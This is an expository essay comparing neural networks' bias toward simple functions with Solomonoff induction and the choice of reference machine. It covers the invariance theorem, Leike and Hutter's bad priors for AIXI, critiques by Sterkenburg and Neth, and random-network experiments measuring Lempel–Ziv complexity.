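# Neural network inductive biases as an implicit choice of reference machine

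## What would it mean for a neural network to have a reference machine?

A learner has to generalise beyond its examples, and the examples alone never determine how. Its inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one function to another when both fit the data. Algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently in the 1960s, favours whatever a short computer program can produce. Deep learning, the practice behind current AI systems, uses neural networks instead. Their designers mostly did not set out to favour short programs, and researchers have had to find out by proof and measurement which functions the networks favour. The two fields meet in the question of whether a network's preferences amount to a preference for short programs in some programming language, and if so, which one.

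Simple counting shows why a learner needs a bias. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) consider an unknown function from the whole numbers 0 to 18 to the same set. A learner sees that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict its value at 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer. A learner who began by treating all functions as equally likely has therefore learned nothing about the value at 0. Most people would guess 0, because f(x) = x looks simpler than x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), which fits just as well and gives 9 modulo 19. Experience with earlier problems does not justify the guess either, because generalizing from those problems to the next one is also induction, and the same counting applies to it.

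So the guess rests on a sense of what is simple, and "simple" needs a definition.

### Programs, machines and coin flips

A program is a string of bits. A machine, in Alan Turing's abstract sense, is a fixed procedure that reads such a string and writes another. Many machines can do only one job, but a universal machine can run any program, given a suitable description of it. An ordinary laptop would be universal if its memory had no limit. More exactly, given a list of all machines, T1, T2, T3 and so on, a machine U is universal if for every Ti there is a string of bits that makes U behave exactly like Ti on whatever comes after it. That string is in effect an interpreter for Ti.

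The reference machine is a universal machine chosen as the fixed standard for measuring all descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine output that string, and the K of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. A string of a million zeros has a low K because a short program, "print 0 a million times", outputs it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K close to a million, because there are too few short programs for most strings to have one. Of all the strings of a given length, fewer than one in a thousand have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

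Solomonoff's step, in 1964, was to turn lengths into probabilities. Feed the reference machine an endless series of fair coin flips as its program, and let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with the string x. This M is the universal prior. The chance that the flips begin with one particular program p is 2^(−|p|), where |p| is the program's length in bits, so

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), with the sum running over the programs p whose output begins with x.

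The definition in *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) avoids double counting by including a program in the sum only if no shorter opening part of it already produces x. A 20-bit program contributes about one millionth to the sum, and a 40-bit program about one trillionth. M(x) is never less than 2^(−K(x)), the contribution of the shortest program. The formula favors simplicity without an explicit rule to do so, because the coin flips are fair and a longer program needs more of them to come out right.

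The predicted probability that the bit a comes next after x is M(xa)/M(x). In effect, this discards every program whose output disagrees with the data and keeps the relative weights of the rest. Suppose the data are a thousand zeros. A program that prints zeros forever fits them, and so does one that prints a thousand zeros and then a 1. But the second program has to contain the number 1,000, which takes roughly ten more bits, so it has about a thousandth of the weight of the first.

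This prior is "universal" because its total penalty for prediction errors exceeds that of any computable rival by at most a fixed amount. U can imitate any machine Ti after reading its interpreter, so M(x) is at least 2^(−L) times the probability that Ti would give to x, where L is the interpreter's length. If the penalty for each bit is −log2 of the probability the predictor gave to the bit that occurred, then M's total penalty exceeds the rival's by at most L, however long the data run on.

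However, no computer can calculate M. Sterkenburg presents a version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam which shows that the same is true of any universal predictor. Given any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns to predict it, so the predictor is not universal.

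K and M also depend on the choice of reference machine, and *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* notes that the theory treats all universal machines equally.

One reason to compare neural networks with the universal prior, which no computer can calculate, is its role in AIXI. Hutter devised AIXI as an idealised agent that uses the universal prior to predict the results of its possible actions and always takes the action with the highest expected total reward. It needs unlimited computation, so it can define ideal behaviour but can't serve as a design. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) regard this combination of optimal prediction and optimal choice as a formal account of intelligence itself, and some AI safety researchers use AIXI as a model when they reason about very capable systems. Critics hold that this model does not describe trained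 networks. They argue that AIXI solves a different problem from the one that advanced AI systems solve, and that there is little reason to expect more training by current methods to turn such systems into anything like it. Some add that anyone who wants to know how networks generalise should study the networks themselves.

A shared prior would not answer all of this. A network that predicts well does not necessarily pursue reward, and AIXI is not part of the world it acts on, as any physical system must be. But if networks start from something like M, theorems about M bear on them. If they start from something else, we lose this reason to think that much of the idealised theory describes them.

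### From random weights to functions

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers. Its basic part, the neuron, multiplies each input by a number, adds up the results, usually adds one more number called a threshold, and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous one as its inputs. The adjustable numbers, including the thresholds, are called weights, and the number of neurons and how they connect is called the architecture.

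Training starts from random weights, typically drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. At each step, gradient descent finds the direction of change in the weights that would lower the loss fastest and moves the weights slightly in that direction. In practice, engineers use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the direction at each step from a few randomly chosen examples.

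Researchers have long searched for simple networks; *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) traces the search to Hinton and van Camp in 1993 and Schmidhuber in 1997. More surprisingly, simple functions may turn up without any search. Making this precise requires separating a network's weights from the function it computes, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. For instance, if two neurons in the same layer swap all their connections, the outputs do not change. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, therefore study the parameter-function map, which takes a network's weights to the function they compute. When the weights are drawn at random, this map gives a distribution over functions, where P(f) is the probability that the network computes the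 function f. This distribution is a Bayesian prior, and it exists before the network has seen any data.

One can work out P(f) by hand for a very small network. An example is a single neuron with no threshold and two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. It has two weights, w1 and w2, and outputs 1 if w1·x1 + w2·x2 is greater than zero and 0 otherwise. It computes a Boolean function, which maps a string of bits to a single bit. With two inputs there are four possible input strings, so there are 2^4 = 16 Boolean functions.

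On the input 00 the sum is zero whatever the weights are, so the output is 0. On 10 the sum is w1, on 01 it is w2, and on 11 it is w1 + w2. The function therefore depends only on the signs of w1, w2 and w1 + w2. Let the two weights be independent draws from the same continuous distribution, symmetric about zero. Each of the four combinations of signs for w1 and w2 then has probability 1/4. If the weights have the same sign, their sum has that sign too. If their signs differ, the sum has the sign of the weight with the larger absolute value. Either weight is equally likely to be the larger, so each combination with differing signs splits into two cases of probability 1/8.

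| Sign of w1 | Sign of w2 | Sign of w1 + w2 | Outputs on 00, 01, 10, 11 | Function | P(f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | 0, 0, 0, 0 | always 0 | 1/4 |
| + | + | + | 0, 1, 1, 1 | x1 or x2 | 1/4 |
| + | − | + | 0, 0, 1, 1 | x1 | 1/8 |
| + | − | − | 0, 0, 1, 0 | x1 and not x2 | 1/8 |
| − | + | + | 0, 1, 0, 1 | x2 | 1/8 |
| − | + | − | 0, 1, 0, 0 | x2 and not x1 | 1/8 |

That makes six functions, and their probabilities add up to 1. The neuron cannot compute the other ten. Eight of them output 1 on the input 00, where this neuron always outputs 0. The ninth, "x1 and x2", would need two weights that are not positive but have a positive sum, and the tenth, "exactly one of x1 and x2", would need two positive weights whose sum is not positive.

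The table also contains a small case of a general theorem. The number of inputs on which the neuron outputs 1 can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the functions with each count have a total probability of 1/4. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved that the same holds for a threshold-free neuron with any number n of inputs: every count from 0 to 2^n − 1 has probability 2^(−n). They fixed the sizes of the weights, varied only the signs, and showed that each of the 2^n choices of signs gives a different count. Very few functions have an extreme count, so each of those functions gets a large share of the probability. Experiments are needed to tell whether larger networks with random weights favour functions that are simple in ways other than having an extreme count.

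### The analogy, and how to keep it from being empty

In the analogy with Solomonoff's construction, random weights take the place of random programs, the architecture takes the place of the machine that runs them, and P(f) takes the place of M.

For the neuron, we can write down a reference machine that reads two or three bits. On 00 it computes "always 0", on 01 it computes "x1 or x2", and on 100, 101, 110 and 111 it computes the remaining four functions. If the bits are coin flips, the machine produces each function with exactly the probability in the table. Each string is the description of its function in the machine's language. "x1 and x2" has no description in this language, although in most programming languages it is exactly as long as "x1 or x2". Adding a threshold to the neuron changes the architecture and lets the language express "x1 and x2" (with both weights at 1 and the threshold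 at −1.5, for example).

But the same trick works for any probability distribution. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that one can always devise a code in which a likely object gets a short description, with a length of about −log2 of its probability. In this weak sense every learner, good or bad, has a preference for short descriptions. Sterkenburg argues that for any computable prediction method, one can choose a universal machine and limits on its resources so that the method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's. He concludes that calling a network's prior a stand-in for "the" universal prior is not very useful, and perhaps not even meaningful.

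That objection defeats the weak reading of the question, and only a stronger reading is worth pursuing. The list of six functions above is a machine, but it isn't universal, and whoever wrote it had to look at the neuron's probabilities first. A substantive claim would be that P(f) tracks description length on a universal machine that could be specified without looking at the network, and that the overhead of translating between the network and that machine is small relative to the lengths being compared. Ebtekar and colleagues expect something close to this to hold in the limit of large models and abundant computation, but they say it remains to be seen whether the bias in weight space extends to all short programs.

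### Where the comparison may fail

The most obvious difference is in how much each can express. M gives some probability to every string that a program can produce, while the neuron gives none to ten of the sixteen functions. Adding neurons fixes this, and Mingard and colleagues show that a single hidden layer of 2^(n−1) + n + 1 neurons is enough to express every Boolean function of n inputs. But that is still a finite list of functions, whereas a universal machine handles inputs of any length. Anything comparable would have to be a family of ever larger networks, or a network that runs repeatedly and can store intermediate results. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, come closer to this when they write out intermediate steps and read them back.

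A network is limited in running time as well as capacity. A plain layered network performs the same fixed number of operations on every input. K ignores running time, so a very short program counts as simple even if it runs for a billion years. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, suggests a fairer comparison that limits programs to a fixed length, a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of steps. These limits make the sum over programs computable, but the guarantee then covers only comparisons with predictors that fit within them. The bounded predictor's total error is at most that of any such predictor plus the length of that predictor's program. It seems right to measure networks against this bounded ideal, since they could hardly meet the unbounded one.

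Because weights are continuous, any single exact setting has probability zero. The counterpart of a program therefore has to be a region of settings that do nearly the same thing, and Bushnaq replaces the sums over programs with integrals over weights. His bound holds for anything with adjustable numbers, including a family of polynomials, but he doubts that random polynomials behave much like random programs. An architecture that can simulate a bounded universal machine is a better candidate. He tried to prove the equivalence for transformers that write out intermediate steps, but got stuck on the unused weights. After a short program ends, the remaining coin flips have no effect. A network's unused weights still take part in the calculation, and it is hard to ensure that they do no harm whatever their values.

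The last difference is in how data change the predictions. Solomonoff's predictor conditions exactly. It removes the hypotheses that the data rule out and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. One can do the same with the neuron. Suppose the only training example is that the input 10 should give 1. Three of the neuron's functions fit this example, "x1 or x2", "x1" and "x1 and not x2". They then have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the output on 11 is 1 with probability 3/4. A learner with no bias would give a probability of 1/2.

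Gradient descent gives different probabilities. The neuron's abrupt step has no useful slope, so we can use a loss that falls smoothly as w1·x1 + w2·x2 rises. On the input 10, the second weight is multiplied by zero, so training never changes w2 and only pushes w1 upwards. Suppose training takes tiny steps and stops as soon as the output is right. If w1 starts positive, it doesn't change. If it starts negative, it ends just above zero, and the sign of w2 then determines the output on 11. The functions "x1 or x2", "x1" and "x1 and not x2" then have probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 3/8, so the output on 11 is 1 with probability 5/8. If training instead continues and w1 grows without limit, "x1 and not x2" disappears and the output on 11 is always 1. Changing only the procedure, with the same prior, data and architecture, therefore moves the probability of a 1 on input 11 from 3/4 to either 5/8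 or 1.

A neuron with two weights is limited evidence about large networks, but the same general worry applies to them. In *Proof idea*, an earlier sketch, Bushnaq describes gradient descent as a "cheap bargain bin" approximation of Bayesian learning on the network. A participant in the online discussion *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* replies that gradient descent and Bayesian learning are typically completely different algorithms, because gradient descent moves locally from its starting point. The participant therefore doubts that the prior explains why deep learning generalises.

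Even if the comparison holds, it may focus on the wrong part of the system. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that it matters little whether an architecture can represent algorithms, and that the important question is where the system gets the assumptions that make induction succeed. In a large language model, many of them may come from people's choice of training data. A reference machine, however, is fixed before any data arrive. If most of a trained network's bias comes from the data, the architecture and the random weights are only part of its machine, and perhaps the smaller part.

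## How much depends on the choice of machine in the ideal theory?

The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string and the universal prior both depend on the reference machine. If the choice of machine made little difference, we could compare a neural network with "the" universal prior without specifying the machine. The usual argument that it makes little difference starts from the invariance theorem.

Let U and V be two universal machines, and write K_U(s) and K_V(s) for the complexity of a string s on each. Because U is universal, some string t makes U treat whatever follows t exactly as V would. Call t a translator, and let c be the length of the shortest one. If p is the shortest program that makes V output s, then t followed by p makes U output s, and therefore

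K_U(s) ≤ K_V(s) + c.

The same argument with the machines swapped gives K_V(s) ≤ K_U(s) + c′, where c′ is the length of the shortest translator in the opposite direction. So for every s, the two complexities differ by at most the larger of c and c′.

A 100-bit translator between two machines is short, equivalent to about a dozen characters of text. A difference of 100 bits matters little for a file of a million bits, but it changes a prior weight of 2^(−K) by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Suppose hypothesis A takes 150 bits to describe on U and only 50 on V, while hypothesis B takes 100 on both. A user of U then considers B 2^50 times as likely as A, and a user of V considers A 2^50 times as likely as B, so their odds differ by a factor of 2^100. Shared evidence does not shrink this factor, because each observation multiplies both users' odds by the same amount. If each observation is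 twice as likely under A as under B, the user of U needs 50 independent observations to reach even odds, and 100 to reach the odds the user of V started with.

Translators can also be much longer. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example. If a string s records the results of a million coin tosses, it almost certainly has no program much shorter than a million bits on an ordinary universal machine. But another machine could output s when its program is the single bit 0, and when the program starts with a 1, drop the 1 and run the rest as the ordinary machine would. This new machine is also universal, but on it s has a complexity of one bit and a probability of more than one half. This is consistent with the invariance theorem because the new machine needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary machine needs a translator of about a million bits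 to imitate the new one, since that translator has to contain s. The same construction works for any finite string.

Sterkenburg points out that the effect of the choice of machine depends on whether we fix the machines or the string first. For any two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per bit goes to zero as the strings get longer. But if we choose the machines after fixing the string, we can make the difference as large as we like, and anyone with a finite set of data has a fixed string.

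*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) shows how the choice of machine can change an ordinary prediction. After ten zeros, most people expect another zero, and in a language like Python the program for endless zeros is shorter than the program for ten zeros followed by endless ones. But on what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, which has different basic operations, the second program is shorter, and that machine's universal prior favours a 1. The name comes from "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald observed so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", and we can call "green" the simpler word only after choosing a language.

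### Prediction recovers from a bad machine, but action may not

Defenders of the universal prior usually reply that the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate, which is largely true for prediction. Suppose a program of length K generates the data. By the bound in the previous section, the universal prior M has a total penalty of at most K bits, however long the data run on. If we always guess the bit to which M assigns the higher probability, each wrong guess means that M gave the true bit a probability of at most one half, which adds at least one bit to the penalty. So we can make at most K wrong guesses. With a 100-bit translator, changing the machine raises this bound by at most 100 errors. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a slightly looser bound of about 1.4 times the program's length, and adds that prediction succeeds in the long run even if the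 choice of machine is terrible.

The same bound covers random sources. If a computable process μ generates the data, M's total penalty exceeds that of someone who knows μ by at most K(μ) bits. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* identifies the inequality behind this bound as the central ingredient of the proof that M's predictions approach the true probabilities. Neth adds that, for any two universal priors, each assigns probability 1 to their predictions converging. This allows exceptions, and Sterkenburg notes that for every pair there are sequences on which the predictions never converge.

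The bound limits the number of errors but not when they occur, so it doesn't guarantee that M will predict another zero after seeing ten. Even for a perfectly regular sequence, the probability M gives to a break in the pattern shrinks more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero. This is because a short program can follow the pattern up to a very large number with a short description, such as 10^100, and then break it. That program keeps a noticeable weight until the data reach that point.

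An agent faces a further difficulty because its observations depend on its actions. Unlike a predictor, which sees the next bit even when it guesses wrong, an agent never finds out what an untried action would have brought. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use this to show how badly the idealised agent AIXI can behave with a badly chosen reference machine. In their setting, an environment is a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards between 0 and 1.

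The "indifference prior" makes AIXI indifferent between all its actions, for example when it has two possible actions, 0 and 1, and cares only about its first m steps.

1. Take an ordinary universal machine U, and build a machine U′ that first reads m extra bits and then an environment program.
2. U′ runs the program as U would, but flips the agent's action at each step where the corresponding extra bit is 1.
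3. Under the universal prior the extra bits are fair coin flips. Whatever the agent chooses, the action that reaches the environment is therefore 0 or 1 with equal probability.
4. Each extra bit affects only one step, so learning it from experience does not help with later steps. All policies have the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

U′ is still universal, because putting m zeros in front of a program makes U′ run it exactly as U would. But all its programs are longer than m bits, and building it requires knowing the agent's lifetime in advance. If the lifetime grows while the machine stays the same, the result no longer holds.

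The "dogmatic prior" does not require a finite lifetime. The construction starts with any computable policy π and a small number ε, say 0.01. It also uses an ordinary universal mixture ξ, a weighted average of all the environments that is the counterpart of M for agents. Another environment, ν, behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from π, an outcome Leike and Hutter call hell. The new prior gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2. It's still universal, since ξ gives some weight to every environment.

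While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict exactly the same observations, so no evidence can change their relative weights. The probability of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε), or about 99%, and departing from π therefore leads to hell with that probability. Even if everything goes perfectly in the other 1% of cases, departing is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), just under 0.01 on a scale where 1 is the highest possible reward throughout. AIXI will therefore follow π as long as it expects π to bring more than 0.01.

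For example, suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π also gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than random guessing. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI still learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, so it isn't a bad forecaster in the usual sense, but it never tests its false belief about the alternatives. If it cares only about the next reward, the threat of hell doesn't affect its choices and it predicts the sequence well.

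These priors also undermine a proposed measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the same machine defines both its prior and the measure. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI built on another machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. They also keep AIXI fixed and change the machine that defines the measure, so that nearly all the weight goes to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores close to 0 and the best agents close to 1. Any computable policy, even "do nothing", comes arbitrarily close to the top score on some version of the measure. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the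 machine. Extra exploration can remove some of this dependence, but the agent must then take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

### The search for a natural machine

The machines in these examples look contrived, so one could try to exclude them. Rathmanner and Hutter regard a machine that makes a random string simple as pathological, like a computer with an arbitrary long number wired into its hardware. They suggest calling a machine natural if it has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. Leike and Hutter consider a stricter version that requires short translators in both directions. This would exclude the machine with the million coin tosses, because one of the translators would have to contain them all.

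But this only moves the choice to the agreed reference machine. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that there is no consensus on one, and that picking "the most natural" would be circular. They argue that the exact choice matters little in practice, since any two intuitively natural machines should have short translators between them. That may be true of programming languages that people have designed, but it is an assumption about those languages, not a theorem about universal machines.

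Even with an agreed reference machine, requiring short translators may not be enough to exclude bad machines. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, the machine behind the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 can imitate the reference machine using a translator of about seven bits. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy, the number ε and the reference machine. That description can also be short if the policy is "always do nothing", so a machine that makes AIXI do nothing could pass the test.

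In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Markus Müller tried to find natural machines without first choosing a reference machine. He started from the asymmetry between the two machines in the coin-toss example, and reasoned that unnatural machines should be hard for other machines to imitate. His procedure starts with any universal machine and feeds it one random bit. What the machine would do with the remaining input defines a new machine. If the new machine would not be universal, he uses the other bit instead. Repeating this gives a random walk among universal machines. If the walk settled into spending a fixed share of its time at each machine, these shares would be natural probabilities for the machines. Averaging the universal priors with these weights would then give a prior that depends on no particular machine.

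The walk has no stable long-run shares, because it can move along an endless series of machines without ever leaving it. Müller constructs such a series, M1, M2, M3 and so on, in which each machine Mi reads i bits. If all of them are 0, Mi turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into the next machine in the series. All of these machines are universal. The chance of leaving the series is 1/2 at M1, 1/4 at M2, 1/8 at M3, and keeps halving, so the chance of never leaving is (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)…, or about 29%.

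Some restricted families of machines do have stable shares, but someone has to choose the family, which brings back the original problem. If we relabel the outputs of all the machines in such a family by a computable rule that gives every string a new name, the machines still imitate each other exactly as before. The new family therefore has equally good probabilities, attached to different strings. Müller compares this to describing a box of gas, where one may list the positions of the particles first or the velocities first. He thinks every attempt to eliminate the choice of machine must fail for this reason. The argument is convincing against attempts that use only the relations between machines, but it doesn't exclude a choice based on something else, such as what the machine's user already knows.

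### Universality and computability

Sterkenburg's objection would remain even if everyone agreed on a machine. He sets out two conditions we might want a universal predictor to meet: it should eventually learn every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable. Putnam's argument, described earlier, shows that no predictor meets both. Solomonoff's theory, in the rigorous form Leonid Levin gave it around 1970, relaxes the second condition in an attempt to avoid the conflict. M is semi-computable, meaning that a program can print ever higher estimates that approach M(x) without showing how close they are. The program runs all possible programs side by side and adds 2^(−|p|) to its estimate whenever it finds another program p whose output begins with x.

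To predict, however, we need the ratio M(xa)/M(x), and a newly found program can raise the denominator without raising the numerator. Sterkenburg shows that the predictions are not even semi-computable. If they were, we could supply 1s until the rising estimate of the probability of another 1 passed one half, then supply a 0, and repeat this forever. The resulting sequence would be computable, but the predictor would keep assigning a probability above one half to a 1 where a 0 comes, although it is supposed to learn every computable sequence. Estimates of the predictions do eventually converge, but more computation does not necessarily improve them. Anyone using them has to stop at some point and make a prediction. A computable stopping rule would make the whole procedure a computable predictor, which cannot be universal, and nobody can carry out the procedure without a computable stopping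 rule.

He also denies that the theory supports Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler hypotheses. The proof that M learns every computable pattern requires only that M give each hypothesis some positive weight, not that simpler hypotheses get more. If we let the choice of machine vary, biased coin flips give exactly the same collection of universal priors as fair ones. With a coin that lands on 1 nine times out of ten, a program of twenty ones has a probability of about 12%, and a program of three zeros only 0.1%. The long-run guarantees are the same even though the longer program is far more likely.

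Rathmanner and Hutter interpret the same mathematics more favourably. They see the universal prior as combining Occam's razor with Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations. A predictor using it learns simple sources quickly, and they argue that no other reasonable prior has substantially better bounds. They also point out a weakness of treating all possibilities as equally likely. If we know nothing about a proportion θ, spreading our belief evenly over θ gives different predictions from spreading it evenly over θ's square root. The universal prior is approximately unaffected by such changes of description. But these advantages hold only up to a constant, which depends on how long a description the rival prior or the change of variables needs. They are therefore weakest when data are few, which is when a learner most needs a good prior.

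Solomonoff hoped that his prior could serve as a gold standard that practical methods would approximate ever more closely. Sterkenburg doubts that this gives machine learning researchers much guidance. There are infinitely many universal priors, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one over another because they all learn every computable pattern. Any computable approximation loses that property. He thinks researchers are then left with little more than advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible, and that it would be more useful to ask what bias a given learning method has and which kinds of data it suits.

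Defenders of the prior appeal to convergence when critics object that it depends on the machine, and to approximations when critics object that nobody can compute it. Neth argues that they cannot use both replies at once, because computable approximations need not converge. By Putnam's argument, each approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different sequences.

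For example, suppose one learner is certain that the data are fair coin flips, while another assigns probability 1/2 to that hypothesis and 1/2 to the hypothesis that every bit is 0. After ten zeros, the second learner assigns a probability of 99.95% to the next bit being 0. The first still assigns 50%, and would do so even after a million more zeros. Neth cites a more general theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, it must also give positive probability to the two priors moving towards complete disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence.

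We could accept only approximations that rule out the same things, but that would assume more about the world than that it is computable, and the universal prior was supposed to need no further assumption. We could also say that the ideal prior represents our real beliefs and the approximations are only tools for calculating them. But Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold an incomputable prior, since it can only represent and act on a computable one.

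The dilemma shows that two good approximations are not guaranteed to agree, though they may still agree on realistic data, and two learners that each give some weight to the other's hypotheses do converge. But a network's prior over functions is computable (to any desired accuracy), so the theorem that all universal priors eventually agree doesn't automatically apply to networks. If two architectures correspond to different reference machines, the difference between them could be permanent.

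### Every prior is a simplicity prior in some language

One can turn any prior into a code that gives probable hypotheses short codewords. Sterkenburg points out that a code also defines a prior if no codeword is the beginning of another. A hypothesis with a codeword of length L then has a weight of 2^(−L).

Of the sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs, a learner might give probability 1/2 to "exactly one of x1 and x2" and 1/30 to each of the other fifteen. The single neuron in the earlier example could not compute "exactly one", but here the codeword for that function is one bit long. The codeword for every other function, including "always 0", is five bits long. If simple functions are those with short codewords in this code, the learner prefers simple functions.

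Requiring a universal machine does not remove this freedom. We can build one that treats the rest of its program as a codeword in the learner's code if the first bit is 0, and runs the rest on an ordinary universal machine if the first bit is 1. Every codeword becomes one bit longer, so the learner's order of preference among the codewords stays the same. The claim that neural networks favour simple functions therefore means very little until someone names the measure of simplicity. If someone fixes the measure before looking at the network, for instance as the size of a function's truth table after compression with a standard program, an experiment can test the claim and could show it to be false.

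## Do networks with random weights favour simple functions?

Only sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs exist, too few to show much about simplicity. With seven inputs, there are 2^7 = 128 input strings, so each function's truth table has 128 bits and there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. Valle Pérez and colleagues looked for a bias towards simple functions using seven inputs, and most later claims about the simplicity of random networks go back to their experiment.

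### Ten billion random networks

Their network has seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons each, and one output. They checked that it can express almost all of the 2^128 functions. They then drew the weights at random, ran the network on all 128 inputs, turned each output into a 0 or a 1, and recorded the truth table. The share of draws that give a function f estimates P(f). They made between 10 million and 10 billion draws, depending on the experiment.

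Some functions came up many times in 10 billion random draws of the weights, although the chance of even one repeat would have been about 10^(−19) if all functions were equally likely. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions by frequency, the frequencies fell steadily across the whole range visible in the sample. Drawing the weights from normal distributions or from uniform distributions of various widths made very little difference to how frequency fell with rank.

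They put the full range of P(f) at 39 orders of magnitude, but nobody has observed such a range. Ten billion draws can't reveal a probability much below 10^(−10), so the observed range is at most about ten orders of magnitude. The larger figure comes from a formula that fits the ranked frequencies well without any adjustable constants,

P(r) = 1/(r · ln N),

where r is a function's rank and N = 2^128 is the number of functions. If the formula holds all the way down, the most common function has a probability of about 1% and the rarest about 3 × 10^(−41). It also implies that the functions common enough to be expected at least once in 10 billion draws have only about a fifth of the total probability. The other four fifths would belong to functions that the experiment mostly missed.

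Some independent evidence supports extrapolating in this way. Other work had shown that a single neuron with seven inputs and a threshold can compute about 8.4 billion functions. Mingard and colleagues fitted a similar formula to the frequencies for this neuron, and it implied 7.6 billion functions, 91% of the true number. But they had to fit the slope in this case, and for a five-input neuron, where they could find every function, the rarest ones did not follow the formula.

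### Measuring the complexity of a truth table

To say whether the common functions are simple, we need a measure of complexity. Kolmogorov complexity K is not computable, and for strings of only 128 bits its value would depend heavily on the reference machine. Valle Pérez and colleagues mainly used Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts the new patterns that appear as one reads a string. Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv introduced it in 1976, and their later extension of it became the basis of Zip files (*Model selection in hybrid quantum neural networks*, 2026).

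To compute it, read the string from left to right and cut it into words. A word continues for as long as an identical stretch of bits starts somewhere earlier in the string, and ends with the first bit that breaks the match. For example, the string 0001101001000101 splits into

0 | 001 | 10 | 100 | 1000 | 101.

The second word starts with 00, which matches the first two bits of the string (the two stretches may overlap), and the 1 breaks the match. The last word repeats earlier bits until the string ends. The string has six words whether it is read forwards or backwards. Its complexity is the average of the two counts times the base-2 logarithm of its length, here 6 × 4 = 24. The string 0101010101010101 splits into two single bits and a long repeat in either direction, so its complexity is 3 × 4 = 12. A string of sixteen zeros has a complexity of 4 by definition, because a program that prints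 n zeros needs little more than the number n.

These strings are also truth tables of four-input functions, with the inputs listed in numerical order. The alternating string is the function "copy the last input". "Copy the second input" has the truth table 0000111100001111, which splits into four words in either direction and so has a complexity of 16. The two functions are equally simple, and their measured complexities differ only because of the order in which we list the inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues consider this effect negligible as long as the order itself is simple. More seriously, the measure detects only repeated stretches of bits, so the binary digits of π have a high Lempel–Ziv complexity even though a short program can generate them.

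With this measure, every function that came up often in the seven-input experiment was simple, and each complex function came up rarely, if at all. The analysis excluded functions that appeared only once, because their true probability may be far lower than their frequency suggests. Several other measures of complexity gave similar patterns.

They also tested a larger, four-layer convolutional network on 1,000 photographs. The same labelling of all 1,000 is unlikely to come up twice, so instead of counting repeats, they drew 250 random settings of the weights and estimated the probability of each resulting labelling with an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. Simpler labellings again had higher probabilities, this time with complexity measured by how easily a small change to an image changes its label.

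### An argument from the coding theorem

Valle Pérez and colleagues expected this result because of a theorem about universal machines. Levin's coding theorem concerns the probability P(x) that a universal machine outputs exactly x and stops when its program consists of coin flips. Like the universal prior, P(x) is never less than 2^(−K(x)). Levin proved that it can't be much larger either, so that

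2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x)+c),

where the constant c does not depend on x. Many long programs could in principle add up to a high probability for a complex output, and the theorem rules this out.

The parameter-function map is not a universal machine. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) derives a weaker result that covers any computable map g from a finite set of inputs to a set of outputs. For a neural network, the inputs are weight settings, rounded to a fixed number of digits, and the outputs are functions.

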